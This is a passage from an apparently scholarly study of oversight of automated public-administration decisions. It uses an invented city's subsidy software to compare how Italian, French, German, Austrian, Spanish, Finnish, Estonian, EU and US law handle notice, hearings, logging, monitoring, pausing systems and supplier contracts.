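The comparison with published criteria is weakest for machine learning. The city might train a model on 5,000 old hardship decisions instead of writing a points table. The model may have learned that families who telephoned often tended to get help, perhaps because officials gave in to persistent callers, even though no one decided that persistence should count. Primerano acknowledges in a footnote that learning systems can go beyond what their designers selected in advance, but he doesn't adjust his general argument to account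 for this. He probably should, because a choice that nobody made cannot be an early exercise of the city's discretion.

The city chose which past decisions to train on, what to predict, and the minimum score for payment. Costantino, in *Public Officials and the Design of Algorithms*, stresses how much such choices determine a system's effects. He cites research on predictive policing, which found that these tools rest on mostly unstated assumptions, including that the future will resemble the past and that omitted variables do not matter. The city could publish its training period and threshold, but residents could not tell from these whether the system gives illness enough weight.

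Caseworkers' judgement is also hard to inspect, since they do not use an explicit list of weights and nobody can see why one family persuaded them more than another. But unlike the model, they have to give reasons that others can dispute, and they will follow an instruction to stop rewarding persistent callers.

The city could come closer to published criteria by changing one fact at a time and recording how the model's score moves. If three more telephone calls raise the score as much as a serious illness does, the council can reject the model. It could also find the pattern acceptable and say so publicly, and people could then debate that choice. The city would have to repeat this process after retraining the model. Primerano values how easily authorities can adjust technical rules, but he also wants predictability, which a family loses if an update changes its score from 62 in May to 57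 in June.

### What is left to verify

The official at the hardship fund can follow the same steps for the points program as for the rent subsidy, and they cover nearly everything except the weights. Officials should not reconsider in each file whether arrears deserve 40 points, since the outcome for families would then depend on which official they got. An official who finds that the table regularly gives bad results should report that to the people who can change it.

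An official who is given a single optimised plan can measure its consequences and ask for the weights behind it. It is most useful to know how much a weight would have to change before the plan did. If the plan moves the bus stop at every plausible weight for walking time, the choice of weight hardly matters, but if the result changes at a plausible weight such as 1.25, the council should decide. When the supplier discloses neither weights nor alternatives, the official can still compare the plan with the existing network, but has no basis for telling residents that the city weighed their interests.

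With a trained model, it helps to separate predictions from valuations. A forecast that 200 people a day will use Mrs Fritz's stop can turn out right or wrong, and the official can compare earlier forecasts with later counts. How much their extra walk should matter is a valuation, which past data cannot confirm. A model that scores hardship from old decisions mixes the two. Its score may accurately predict what earlier officials would have done, but the official still has to decide whether this family should get the money.

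## How the people affected take part before the decision

The family without heating and the applicant with back pay each knew a fact that should have changed the result but that the software did not take into account. An official reviewing the file may miss such a fact, but the person concerned will usually point it out if the authority tells her in time what it is about to decide and on what basis. Participation, the right of people affected by an open procedure to be informed and heard, is therefore a way of checking the output as well as a matter of fairness. Ramotti (2024), in *Participation in algorithmic administrative decision-making*, places it within midway control, alongside the official's verification.

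An applicant can help check a result only if she knows that software is involved, understands roughly how it reaches a result, and sees the data and rules it used in her case. She then needs a chance to respond while the result is still a proposal, and an official who has to answer her.

### Notice that software is used

Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration (CRPA), an individual decision based on algorithmic processing must include a notice of that fact. Ferrari Zumbini adds that the notice must state the purpose of the processing and the person's right to ask for the rules behind it. The article, whose text Botti reproduces, puts the notice in the decision itself, although Ferrari Zumbini in one passage describes authorities as informing people in advance. A refused applicant can therefore still appeal, but learns about the software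 too late to correct a draft of the decision.

Another French rule, Article L. 312-1-3, requires authorities above a certain size to publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. An applicant could look these up before applying, though few people would think to do so.

In Italy, Law 241 of 1990 requires an authority to notify people when it opens a procedure. The notice names the office and the person in charge, states the subject and the deadline, and explains how to see the documents. Ramotti points out that it also tells people about the electronic file, which authorities must keep under the digital administration code. Law 241 does not require the notice to mention software. The 2025 law on AI requires authorities to tell people how an AI system works, but it may not cover rule-based programs. The invented city could add a sentence about its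 software to the opening notice.

### Information an applicant can use

On request, a French authority must disclose the parameters and weights used in the processing, how far the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, and what operations the program carried out. For the applicant with back pay, this would be a few lines, including the two sums that the program added together. She would probably spot the second one at once. This is close to the information she needs, but she can request it only after the decision.

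An applicant would gain much less from the source code. Ferrari Zumbini warns that disclosing a system completely can backfire if the authority releases more technical material than anyone can work through. That is a good reason to send applicants something shorter, but it does not justify keeping the code secret, because other people can read it for them.

In 2018 the foundation Civio asked for access to BOSCO, the program that checks eligibility for Spain's electricity discount. Civio obtained the technical specification and test results, but the ministry withheld the source code, and two lower courts accepted that intellectual property and security justified this. The supreme court disagreed in September 2025. The judges treated access to public information as a right with constitutional weight, which matters more when a program determines who receives a social benefit. They also considered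 that the administration owned the program, so no outside company would lose a trade secret. On security, they reasoned that disclosure can push an authority to design a program more carefully and lets outsiders find weaknesses it has missed.

Civio waited seven years for this ruling, too long for any household to have used it to correct a red flag in time. The ruling is useful because it lets an organisation with programmers look for a fault that affects everyone. Civio worked out the errors it alleges, concerning widows and large families, from documents it already had. A plain description of the rules may therefore reveal many errors, including conditions that conflict with the law. The code is still needed to check whether the program follows that description.

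### Access to the data and assumptions

The applicant also needs to see what the authority holds about her. Judgment 4929 of 2025, on the farm-subsidy file that an Italian authority said it could not extract, supports such access. As Botti quotes it, the authority with primary responsibility for managing and paying the subsidies may not use computer mechanisms that it says it cannot know as an excuse. If necessary, it must obtain the data from whoever runs the system.

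Third parties had requested the file for a future civil lawsuit. The court's reasoning seems to apply more strongly to an applicant whose own procedure is still open, because Law 241 gives her a right to inspect the file and she needs it to defend herself. But the dispute was about stored data, so the judgment does not solve the problem that an authority could hand over every input and still be unable to explain how a learned model turned them into a score.

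Dutch authorities relied on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature areas, when they granted permits to livestock farms. Environmental groups challenged some of these permits. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, warned that people facing a partly automated decision may be unable to check how the authority reached it, which puts them at a disadvantage when they argue against it. The court required the government to publish all the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations in good time, without waiting to be asked, and in a form accessible to outsiders.

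According to *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026), Dutch case law now treats such disclosure as a fallback where the general statute on administrative law has gaps, and the disclosure extends to inputs specific to one person. The duty to publish without a request is especially useful for checking, because people cannot ask about an assumption they have never heard of. A neighbour who reads that the calculation assumes 200 cows can reply that the barn holds 300, which officials at the ministry may not know even if they understand the model well.

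### The Italian warning before a refusal

Articles 7 to 10-bis of Law 241 contain the Italian rules on participation. Under Article 7, the authority notifies the people the measure will directly affect, and any others it could harm if the authority can easily identify them. Article 8 sets out what the notice must contain. Under Article 9, anyone whose interests the measure could harm may join the procedure, including associations that represent a shared interest. Under Article 10, participants may inspect the documents and submit written statements and evidence, which the authority must assess if they are relevant.

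Ramotti lists wide exceptions. An authority can postpone the opening notice if the matter is urgent, and it does not have to send one for plans, regulations and other general acts. The bus network in Wantaa would probably count as a general act in Italy, so Mrs Fritz would have to rely on whatever consultation the city chose to hold.

The city also sends the opening notice before the program has calculated a result, so the applicant cannot yet object to the result. Article 10-bis, which Parliament added in 2005, addresses this problem for procedures that start with an application. Before refusing an application, the authority must tell the applicant its reasons. She has ten days to reply with statements and documents, and the deadline for the procedure stops running in the meantime. If the authority still refuses, it must explain in the measure why her reply did not persuade it.

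For the rent subsidy, letting the applicant respond before the decision is probably the most effective check available. The city writes that it counted €16,500 in wages and a further payment of €2,400, against a limit of €18,000. The applicant replies that the €2,400 was for last year's work and attaches a letter from her employer. The refusal is still a draft, so an official can correct it in minutes. She can identify the error only because the city gave the figures. If it had written only that she "does not meet the requirements", she would not have known what to correct.

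The article does not apply to competitions, or to applications for pensions and welfare benefits that social security institutions handle. These exclusions cover several kinds of mass procedure in which software is most attractive. The article covers the invented city's subsidy as long as every qualifying household gets the money. If the city instead ranked families for a limited fund, a court might treat the procedure as a competition, and the applicant would lose her right to a warning.

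### When a missing notice has no consequences

Article 21-octies weakens these rights. Under it, a court does not annul a bound measure for a procedural defect if the measure's content clearly could not have been different. The court also does not annul a measure, even a discretionary one, for a missing opening notice if the authority proves that the result would have been the same. Since 2020 the authority can no longer use this second rule to excuse a missing warning under Article 10-bis, but the rule on bound measures remains.

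Software makes this rule riskier because an authority that forgot to hear the applicant could rerun the program, get €18,900 again, and present this as proof that nothing she said would have mattered. The second run shows only that the program gives the same result for the same data. A court should ask what she would have said and whether the regulation, correctly applied, would then have led to a grant.

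*Decisione vincolata e garanzie procedimentali* (2025), a note on a Council of State judgment of November 2024, supports this view, arguing that participation is relevant and obligatory even for bound decisions if the authority has to make a specific inquiry to establish the facts. For example, the law leaves the city no choice about the refused applicant's subsidy once it knows her income, but the city has her income wrong.

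### Software that leaves no gap

In a fully automated procedure, the program may gather the data, apply the rule and issue the measure within seconds. Ramotti finds it hard to identify any point in this process at which the authority could talk to the person affected. She reports a proposal to borrow "notice and comment" from agency rulemaking, so that the authority would announce the automated result and then invite objections. Other scholars reply that Italian law has no rule for this, and that the software has taken over the role of the official who would have to listen. Ramotti concludes that the legislature should intervene.

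That conclusion seems too pessimistic for applications. Article 10-bis already requires a pause between a proposed refusal and the final measure, and it makes no exception for automated procedures. A program that refuses applications instantly therefore breaks an existing rule. This is not technically difficult to fix. The system could send the reasons, hold the refusal for ten days, and pass the case to an official if the applicant replies. Ramotti cites scholars who expect software to make third parties easier to identify and to cut the time and cost of notifying them, which would give authorities less excuse for skipping the notice.

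Article 10-bis does not apply to procedures that an authority starts itself, such as recovering an overpayment, and the opening notice may give little information about the sum that the program will eventually calculate. Notice and comment would clearly improve these procedures.

### Germany: no invitation, but a duty to listen

As Ferrari Zumbini writes, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a prior hearing (section 28) and is particularly strict about giving reasons (section 39), but both sections contain exceptions for automation. An authority that issues administrative acts with the help of automatic equipment may omit the hearing if the circumstances do not call for one, and may omit the reasons on similar terms. German courts have also generally held that refusing an application does not interfere with existing rights, so an applicant for a subsidy may have no right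 to a hearing even when an official handles the whole application. Many scholars disagree with the courts.

In return, section 24 protects statements people make without being asked. Since 2017, an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions has had to consider factual statements, such as the applicant's note about back pay, that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss.

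This duty works only if an official reads the note. German tax returns have a field for information that the taxpayer thinks needs individual attention, and an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the return. A general comments box that sends every case with an entry to an official could be nearly as bad as one that nobody reads, if half the applicants use it for comments that need no review, such as thanks. The city would do better to add a specific question, such as whether any of the payments were for work in an earlier year.

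Section 24 assumes that people can submit their statement. The company in judgment 8537 of October 2024 could not, because the compulsory program for agricultural aid had no room for all the company's activities. Botti shows that the Italian judges relied on two general rules, that authorities and citizens must deal with each other cooperatively and in good faith, and that authorities must use technology to simplify matters. It follows that a rigid form must not disadvantage the person filling it in. The judges did not prescribe a remedy, but an authority could presumably comply by accepting an attachment or a letter.

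### Can an Austrian applicant stop the machine?

Ferrari Zumbini writes that Austria grants a stronger right, under which a person facing an unfavourable automated decision can have the process halted and ask a human to take over. Her source, the Austrian chapter of the same comparative study, is more cautious. Zußner (2026), in *Austria*, argues that the constitution requires one of several arrangements. The person must be able to make a statement before the automated run, for instance in the application, or during it, with the system paused until the statement is made. Failing that, it must be possible to suspend the automated decision and replace it with a human one.

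Halting the process is thus one way for an authority to meet the requirement, not a right that every applicant can invoke. Zußner cites no statute that grants such a right. He derives the requirement from the constitutional principles of equality and the rule of law, under which a decision without a fair hearing is arbitrary. He also thinks a later court hearing does not make up for the lack of one during the procedure. The requirement is a substantial protection, but an authority with a well-designed application form might meet it without stopping the program.

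A statement in the application gives the applicant enough opportunity to comment only if the program uses nothing except what the applicant entered. Zußner says that the authority must let people comment on its findings of fact, and an application comes before there are any findings. The refused applicant could have described her job in full and still had no opportunity to dispute the figure of €18,900, because the program obtained its data from her employer.

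Under Spain's general rules on hearings, an authority may skip the hearing if it relies only on the facts, arguments and evidence that the person put forward. This exception is sensible for automated procedures too. As authorities connect more databases to their software, fewer applications will qualify for it.

### A reply that deals with the objection

Ferrari Zumbini reports that when French law provides for an exchange of arguments, a human decision-maker must assess what the parties submit. This exchange does not normally cover decisions on a person's own application, so French applicants, like German ones, may hear nothing until they are refused. Italy's Article 10-bis is unusual in covering this situation and requiring a written answer.

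An answer to her letter would address the fact she raised, for example by saying that the employer's records show that the €2,400 was a bonus for this year. She could then check the records and dispute the point. If the city replies only, "We have considered your comments, but they do not change the result," it acknowledges the letter without answering it. Running the program again on the same data would not answer it either.

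Ramotti sees the person in charge of the procedure as the link between the people affected and the algorithm. That official explains how the algorithm works, supervises it and corrects it where necessary. Officials can do this only if they have the power to change the data in the case. A help desk that can only forward complaints to the software supplier does not give people a useful way to participate.

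### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Authorities sometimes object that people who know how a system works will adapt their behaviour to it. This argument is weak in the case of the rent subsidy, because households qualify by staying below an income limit that is already in a public regulation. Someone might ask an employer to postpone a bonus to stay below the limit, but could do so just as easily if officials calculated eligibility by hand.

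The objection is much stronger for software that selects cases for investigation. If a fraud model flags people who changed address in the three months before applying, a fraudster who knows this will wait four months after moving to apply. German tax law therefore bars publishing details of the tax offices' risk systems where this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Such secrecy is defensible where the flag only prompts a closer look and the authority then shows the person what it found, as with the false invoice found in a tax audit. If the authority decides the case on the score alone, secrecy would leave the person with no findings to respond to.

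Delaying disclosure is another possible compromise. A French students' union wanted to know how universities select applicants, including through algorithms, but the education code protected the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations. As Botti recounts, the Constitutional Council accepted this secrecy in April 2020 only while the national admissions round was under way. Once the round has ended, universities may not refuse access to the criteria or hide how far they used algorithms. This helps next year's applicants and anyone looking for discrimination. But a student with a wrong mark in her file learns about the method only after the places have gone, so later disclosure cannot replace a chance for applicants to check their own data beforehand.

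### The cost in a mass procedure

Writing to thousands of people and reading their replies takes time that authorities bought the software to save, but not every case has to wait. The city can pay the 7,000 households with proposed grants while the other 3,000 consider their letters. Sending those letters costs almost nothing if the program fills in the figures.

Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 families reply, among them 45 of the 60 whom the software wrongly proposed to refuse. At ten minutes per reply, officials spend 100 hours and find 45 errors. If they had spent those hours on 600 files picked at random, they would have opened only about 12 of the 60 wrong ones. The families also explain in their replies what is wrong, so after a few letters about back pay somebody should look at the program and find the missing clause. The other 15 families would then benefit without having written.

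The figures are invented, but the advantage exists whenever people with a good reason to object are more likely to reply than everyone else. This isn't certain, because families who struggle with official letters, have no one to help them or have moved since applying may be the least likely to answer, and some of them will have irregular work and complicated pay slips. If only five of the 60 were among the 600 who replied, the city would have done worse than if it had picked files at random. It could not tell this from the number of replies, and it should not treat silence as agreement that the income figure is right.

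## Monitoring and stopping a system while it is in use

Some families that the invented city wrongly proposes to refuse will never answer its letter, so the city needs a way to find errors that does not depend on their replies. It can monitor the system's overall results for signs of error, provided that it keeps good records and somebody has the power to stop the program.

Tests before launch are not enough, because a program that passed every test can still go wrong later if the supplier updates it or an employers' database changes the way it reports wages. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) argues that most schemes for holding public algorithms to account are static assessments, which overlook the organisation the system works in.

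### What a log should contain

Traceability depends on logs, the records that software writes as it works. Ferrari Zumbini compares them to the minutes and files of a traditional procedure. For the applicant with back pay, a useful log entry would look like this:

| Item | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wages of €16,500 and a payment of €2,400, from the employer's payroll record of 3 March | Did the program have the right facts, and who supplied them? |
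| Version | Program version 3.1 | Which other cases did this version handle? |
| Rule or model | Income conditions in force from 1 January | Did the coded rule match the regulation on that day? |
| Intermediate result | Counted income of €18,900 | At which step did the error arise? |
| Output | Proposed refusal, 4 March | What did the official have to decide on? |
| Official's action | Opened the pay slip, changed the income to €16,500, granted the subsidy | Did a person check the result, and why did they depart from it? |

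If an auditor learns that the program has no back-pay clause, they can search the log for refusals in which a payment on top of regular wages pushed the counted income over €18,000, and then open only the pay slips for those cases. If the log held only outputs, the auditor would have to go through all 3,000 refusals.

For rule-based software, the city could keep only the inputs and the exact program, without the intermediate results, because running the program again gives the same answer. For a learned model, the city must also keep the trained model, since a retrained one may give a different score. A language model can produce a different summary of the same file each time, so the log has to include the text that the official saw.

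Logs often leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the EU's logging rule, argues that current logs mainly record inputs, outputs, versions and errors, while many serious failures come from how people and software work together, for instance when nobody carries out the oversight that everyone assumes is happening. A log entry showing that an official opened a pay slip for four seconds does not prove that the official checked it properly, but it is better evidence than a signature.

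Recording human actions also guards against misuse of the power to intervene. Ferrari Zumbini describes how local authorities in Henan, China, manipulated a Covid-tracking algorithm in 2022 to give high-risk red codes to hundreds of people planning to protest about a financial scandal. The codes stopped these people from travelling, and no court annulled them. A log of who changed each code would have been valuable evidence, but only to somebody independent enough to use it.

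Countries differ in how strictly they require such records. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires traceability only in general terms. In Estonia, X-Road connects the public databases and records every access and exchange of data. Those records show where the €2,400 came from, but not what the program did with it. The United Kingdom has no statute requiring logs of automated decisions, but an authority that has to defend one in court will need evidence of how the system works.

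### Refusals, overrides and complaints

Monitoring mostly means counting a few things regularly and comparing the counts with their usual levels. Suppose the city's 10,000 applications arrive at a steady 500 a week. With a refusal rate of 30%, the software proposes about 150 refusals a week. The number varies by chance, and the usual measure of this variation, the standard deviation, is √(500 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 10. If nothing has changed, the weekly number should stay within three standard deviations of the average, between 120 and 180, in all but about three weeks in a thousand.

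In week nine the supplier installs an update, and the software proposes 190 refusals. The city breaks the figure down by group and finds that nearly all the increase comes from people who changed jobs during the year. Of the week's 500 applicants, 100 are in this group, and the software proposes refusing 70 of them instead of the usual 30. The new version double-counts the month in which they changed jobs.

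This fault might not have shown in the total if the group had been smaller. With 20 job-changers a week, it would raise their refusals from six to 14 and the total from 150 to 158, which is well within the normal range for the total. But 14 is about four standard deviations above the group's average. Monitoring groups separately therefore catches faults that don't show in the total, but it also produces false alarms. A city that checks 20 groups every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year and should expect about three alarms by chance alone, or more if the mix of applicants varies with the season.

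An alarm is a reason to look at files, since refusals can rise without any fault in the system. A publicity campaign, for example, might attract many families who earn too much to qualify. To check whether an update caused the rise instead, the city can run the same 500 applications through the old and new versions. If the old version proposes 150 refusals and the new one 190, the campaign cannot explain the 40 extra refusals, and officials can examine the cases in which the versions disagree. Ideally, the city makes this comparison before it installs any update. To do so, it needs the stored inputs and the old version.

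The override rate is more informative alongside the refusal rate. Suppose officials have been rejecting about three proposed refusals a week. If that number stays at three after the update, they are letting the new errors through. If it jumps to 40, they are catching most of them, and the city should fix the program rather than leave officials to correct its errors by hand. Complaints confirm a problem but arrive late, because families need time to read a letter and reply. By then the program may have handled another 1,000 applications.

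None of these counts would reveal the missing back-pay clause, because the omission causes about three wrong refusals a week from the first day and so produces no sudden change. Finding it requires applicants' objections or a random sample of files.

Learned models need another check, because they can become less accurate even when nobody changes them. Suppose officials used to find false information in 30 of every 100 applications with a high risk score, but find it in only 15 of the next 100. Applicants or their circumstances have probably changed since the training period. A high score is then a weaker reason to investigate someone, even if the share of people flagged has stayed the same.

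### When to pause, and what happens then

The city should decide in advance what value will trigger a pause. During an alarm, people have good reasons to wait another week, such as a growing backlog or a supplier who promises a fix by Friday. Suppose the rule is that after more than 180 proposed refusals in a week, the program must stop issuing proposals until somebody has explained the increase. The official on duty then does not have to persuade anyone before the program is paused.

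At 40 minutes per application, handling 500 applications a week by hand takes about 333 hours, or nine full-time officials. A city without nine spare officials cannot keep the system fully stopped for long. A more limited measure is usually better. The city could send only the 100 job-changers to officials, which takes 67 hours, or go back to the old version while the supplier repairs the new one. It could also keep processing grants and hold all refusals, since the fault in this example makes the software count too much income, not too little.

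The right fallback depends on who would be harmed while the system is down. If the program also renews existing subsidies, switching it off could leave thousands of families without rent money, so payments should continue until an official has reviewed each case. If the software selects people for fraud investigations, the safe choice is to stop flagging new people. After a pause, officials can use the log to find and reopen every decision the city made using the faulty version.

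### The European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act legally requires part of this for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The duties are in *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, which the European Commission reproduces online.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, including the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The provider of a benefits system has to work out what to log from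 these purposes, and could reasonably leave out what the official using the system did.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, and disregard or reverse an output. These people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define that state for an authority paying benefits, so the authority should agree with its provider on what happens to payments and open cases when the system stops.

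Under Article 26, a public authority that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The article sets no numerical threshold for suspension. A public authority that never counts refusals by group may therefore never have reason to consider that anything is wrong, although it would then struggle to show that it had monitored the system.

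The deployer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, but at least six months. Six months is too short for most administrative decisions. The Italian teachers waited nearly three years for their corrected assignments, and some failures come to light even later. An authority should keep logs at least until people can no longer challenge the decisions, within the limits of data protection law.

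These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, became law. It did not change the wording of the three articles but delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

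The Act will apply to systems already in service before the new date only once somebody significantly changes their design, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model came into use, so a city that buys an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 can apparently rely on the later deadline too. Adding a forgotten clause would hardly count as a significant change in design. Unfortunately, an authority whose monitoring shows that an old system needs a thorough redesign has a reason to put it off until 2030.

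The Omnibus also made it easier to monitor systems for bias. To find out whether a system treats an ethnic group or people with an illness worse than others, an authority needs sensitive data that it normally may not use. A new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The authority may do so only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate, and it must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The article does not require authorities to look for bias, but after the Dutch child benefits affair, an authority would find it hard to justify not doing so.

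The city's rent-subsidy software probably falls outside all of this, because it only applies conditions that people wrote. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the Omnibus lists expert systems as an AI technology.

### Spain, Finland and Estonia

Some national rules also cover conventional programs. Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 applies to administrative acts that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee being directly involved. Before using such a procedure, the authority must name the body or bodies responsible for its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body that is responsible for the decision if someone challenges it.

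The rule prevents the common situation in which the IT department and the benefits office each think the other is watching the results. It does not specify what the named body must measure or when it must intervene, so an authority could comply by publishing a name and then do very little.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, require more continuous work. They allow automated decisions only under processing rules that people have written in advance, which in practice excludes models that learn their own rules. The authority must monitor the quality of the automated decisions and deal with errors. This approach fits the city's software well. Limiting automation to written rules also makes the duty manageable, because an official who finds a wrong decision can trace it to a particular rule and correct the rule.

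In Estonia, according to Ferrari Zumbini, a human must step in whenever the algorithm cannot safeguard important values, such as privacy, security or the correctness of the decision. Officials must configure the system properly beforehand and keep monitoring its results, and they can breach their duties merely by choosing a system that is too opaque or unreliable.

Taken literally, a duty to step in whenever a decision would be incorrect covers all 40 extra refusals in week nine, but officials cannot act on errors they have not noticed. For the duty to work, they need something like the city's limit of 180 so that they know when to start looking. Estonia is preparing general rules on automation for its administrative procedure law, and those rules would be a good place to require such limits.

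### The American memorandum and its deadline

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide who gets federal benefits is high-impact, whether or not an official supervises the system. It excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, so it would not cover a federal version of the city's program, even if that version counted a month twice.

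For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system, assess its impact, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. They must also monitor it for unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its context or data. Human oversight must suit the use, and where practicable the system must have a fail-safe against significant harm. Agencies had 365 days to put these practices in place, and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, but the waiver must be justified in writing, renewed yearly and summarised publicly.

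The Trump administration's M-25-21 replaced the binding rules for agencies in OMB director Shalanda Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but kept monitoring, human oversight, appeals and the duty to discontinue. Ferrari Zumbini writes that the administration "radically scaled back" the human oversight that its predecessor had favoured, which exaggerates the change in these rules but is not baseless.

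The new rules removed or weakened several protections. HIMSS's *OMB Requirements for AI Fact Sheet* (2024) summarises the 2024 rules as requiring human review of each covered system at least once a year, with oversight from an internal authority that was not directly involved in developing or running it. The new rules require "periodic" human review "where feasible". They keep an independent reviewer for the impact assessment, but no longer require a yearly independent review of the running system.

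Crowell's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, a law firm's summary, lists other duties from 2024. Agencies had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let people opt for a human instead. They also had to stop using a system if they could not mitigate discrimination it caused. None of these duties is among the minimum practices in M-25-21. For monitoring, the most important loss is probably the duty to stop. M-25-21 still directs agencies to look for violations of civil rights law and implement appropriate mitigations, but it does not expressly require them to stop using a system if mitigation fails.

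The deadline passed on 3 April 2026, with mixed results. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their public inventories of AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring procedures still in progress and no completed independent review.

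Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools. This may well be correct, since general office software is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But because an agency can exempt a tool this way without changing it, outsiders need to see the agency's reasons. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither published updated inventories nor replied.

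A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the new memorandum retained most of the earlier risk management practices, which effectively gave agencies two years to prepare. The inventories list the practices agencies say they have adopted. A better test of the memorandum would be how many errors monitoring has found and whether an agency has ever paused a system because its results had become worse, but the inventories do not include this information.

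### When a supplier owns the system

Many authorities buy their software, and in the United Kingdom private companies produce nearly all the AI that the public sector uses. The supplier may then store the logs, install the updates and control the stop button. The authority is still responsible for the measures, and under the Italian farm-subsidy judgment it cannot excuse itself by blaming whoever runs the computers.

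An authority can do a good deal of monitoring without the supplier's help. It knows how many people it refuses, how often its officials override a proposal and who complains. It can also test a system without access to the code, model or data. OMB suggests that agencies in this position query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. The city could keep 200 old applications with known answers and run them every week. If an answer changes without an announced update, the city knows that something in the system has changed.

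The city should vary these cases and not give the supplier the answers. OMB warns agencies to make sure vendors do not train their systems on the test data, because a system can then pass the test and still do badly on real cases. These tests can show that job-changers now get refusals, but testers need either luck or the intermediate results to find the double-counted month.

To monitor and stop a system in use, the authority depends on its contract with the supplier. The contract should let the authority read and export complete logs for as long as people can challenge its decisions. This is particularly important because the AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, and they may control none if the supplier runs the whole system on its own servers. The supplier should announce every update in advance, describe what it changes, and let the authority test it on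 stored cases before it goes live. The authority also needs the right to immediately pause the system or return to the previous version, without paying a penalty or waiting for the supplier to agree that there is a fault.

Ferrari Zumbini reports that Dutch authorities use standard clauses under which the purchasing body keeps ultimate responsibility, and that tender documents often require the supplier to provide transparency and documentation and to allow human intervention. Standard clauses are especially useful for small authorities, which have little bargaining power against a large company and may not employ anyone who knows what to ask for.

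The right to stop a system is of little use to an authority that cannot work without it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to consider data portability and interoperability so that they do not become dependent on one vendor. If the authority can export its case data in a format that other software can read, it can move to another vendor, or at least give its officials usable files while the system is paused.

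The authority has to settle all of this before it signs the contract, because afterwards the supplier can charge extra for log access or refuse it. FAS, an American science policy organisation, found that the layers of federal guidance make it hard for agencies and vendors to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks. It makes sense to do so before the call for tenders, when the authority can still require bidders to provide log access and accept its right to pause the system.

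## Checking every case or a selection

Monitoring would not reveal the missing back-pay clause, so someone has to review individual files. Reviewing all 10,000 of the invented city's proposals at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, and a tax authority with millions of returns could not find enough staff to check them all. It can instead select cases by class of decision, with a filter that picks out risky ones, or at random.

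Whichever method an authority uses, some people will get a decision that no official has looked at. In the EU, the authority needs a law that permits automation to make such decisions.

### Choosing by class of decision

An authority can check most closely the kinds of decision that do the most harm when they are wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends more robust and formal oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts that lower risks may justify lighter oversight.

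Canada applies this idea through a points system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department must complete the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. The current edition has 65 questions about risk, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers can total up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at level I, which means little or no impact. Level II goes up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV up to 100%.

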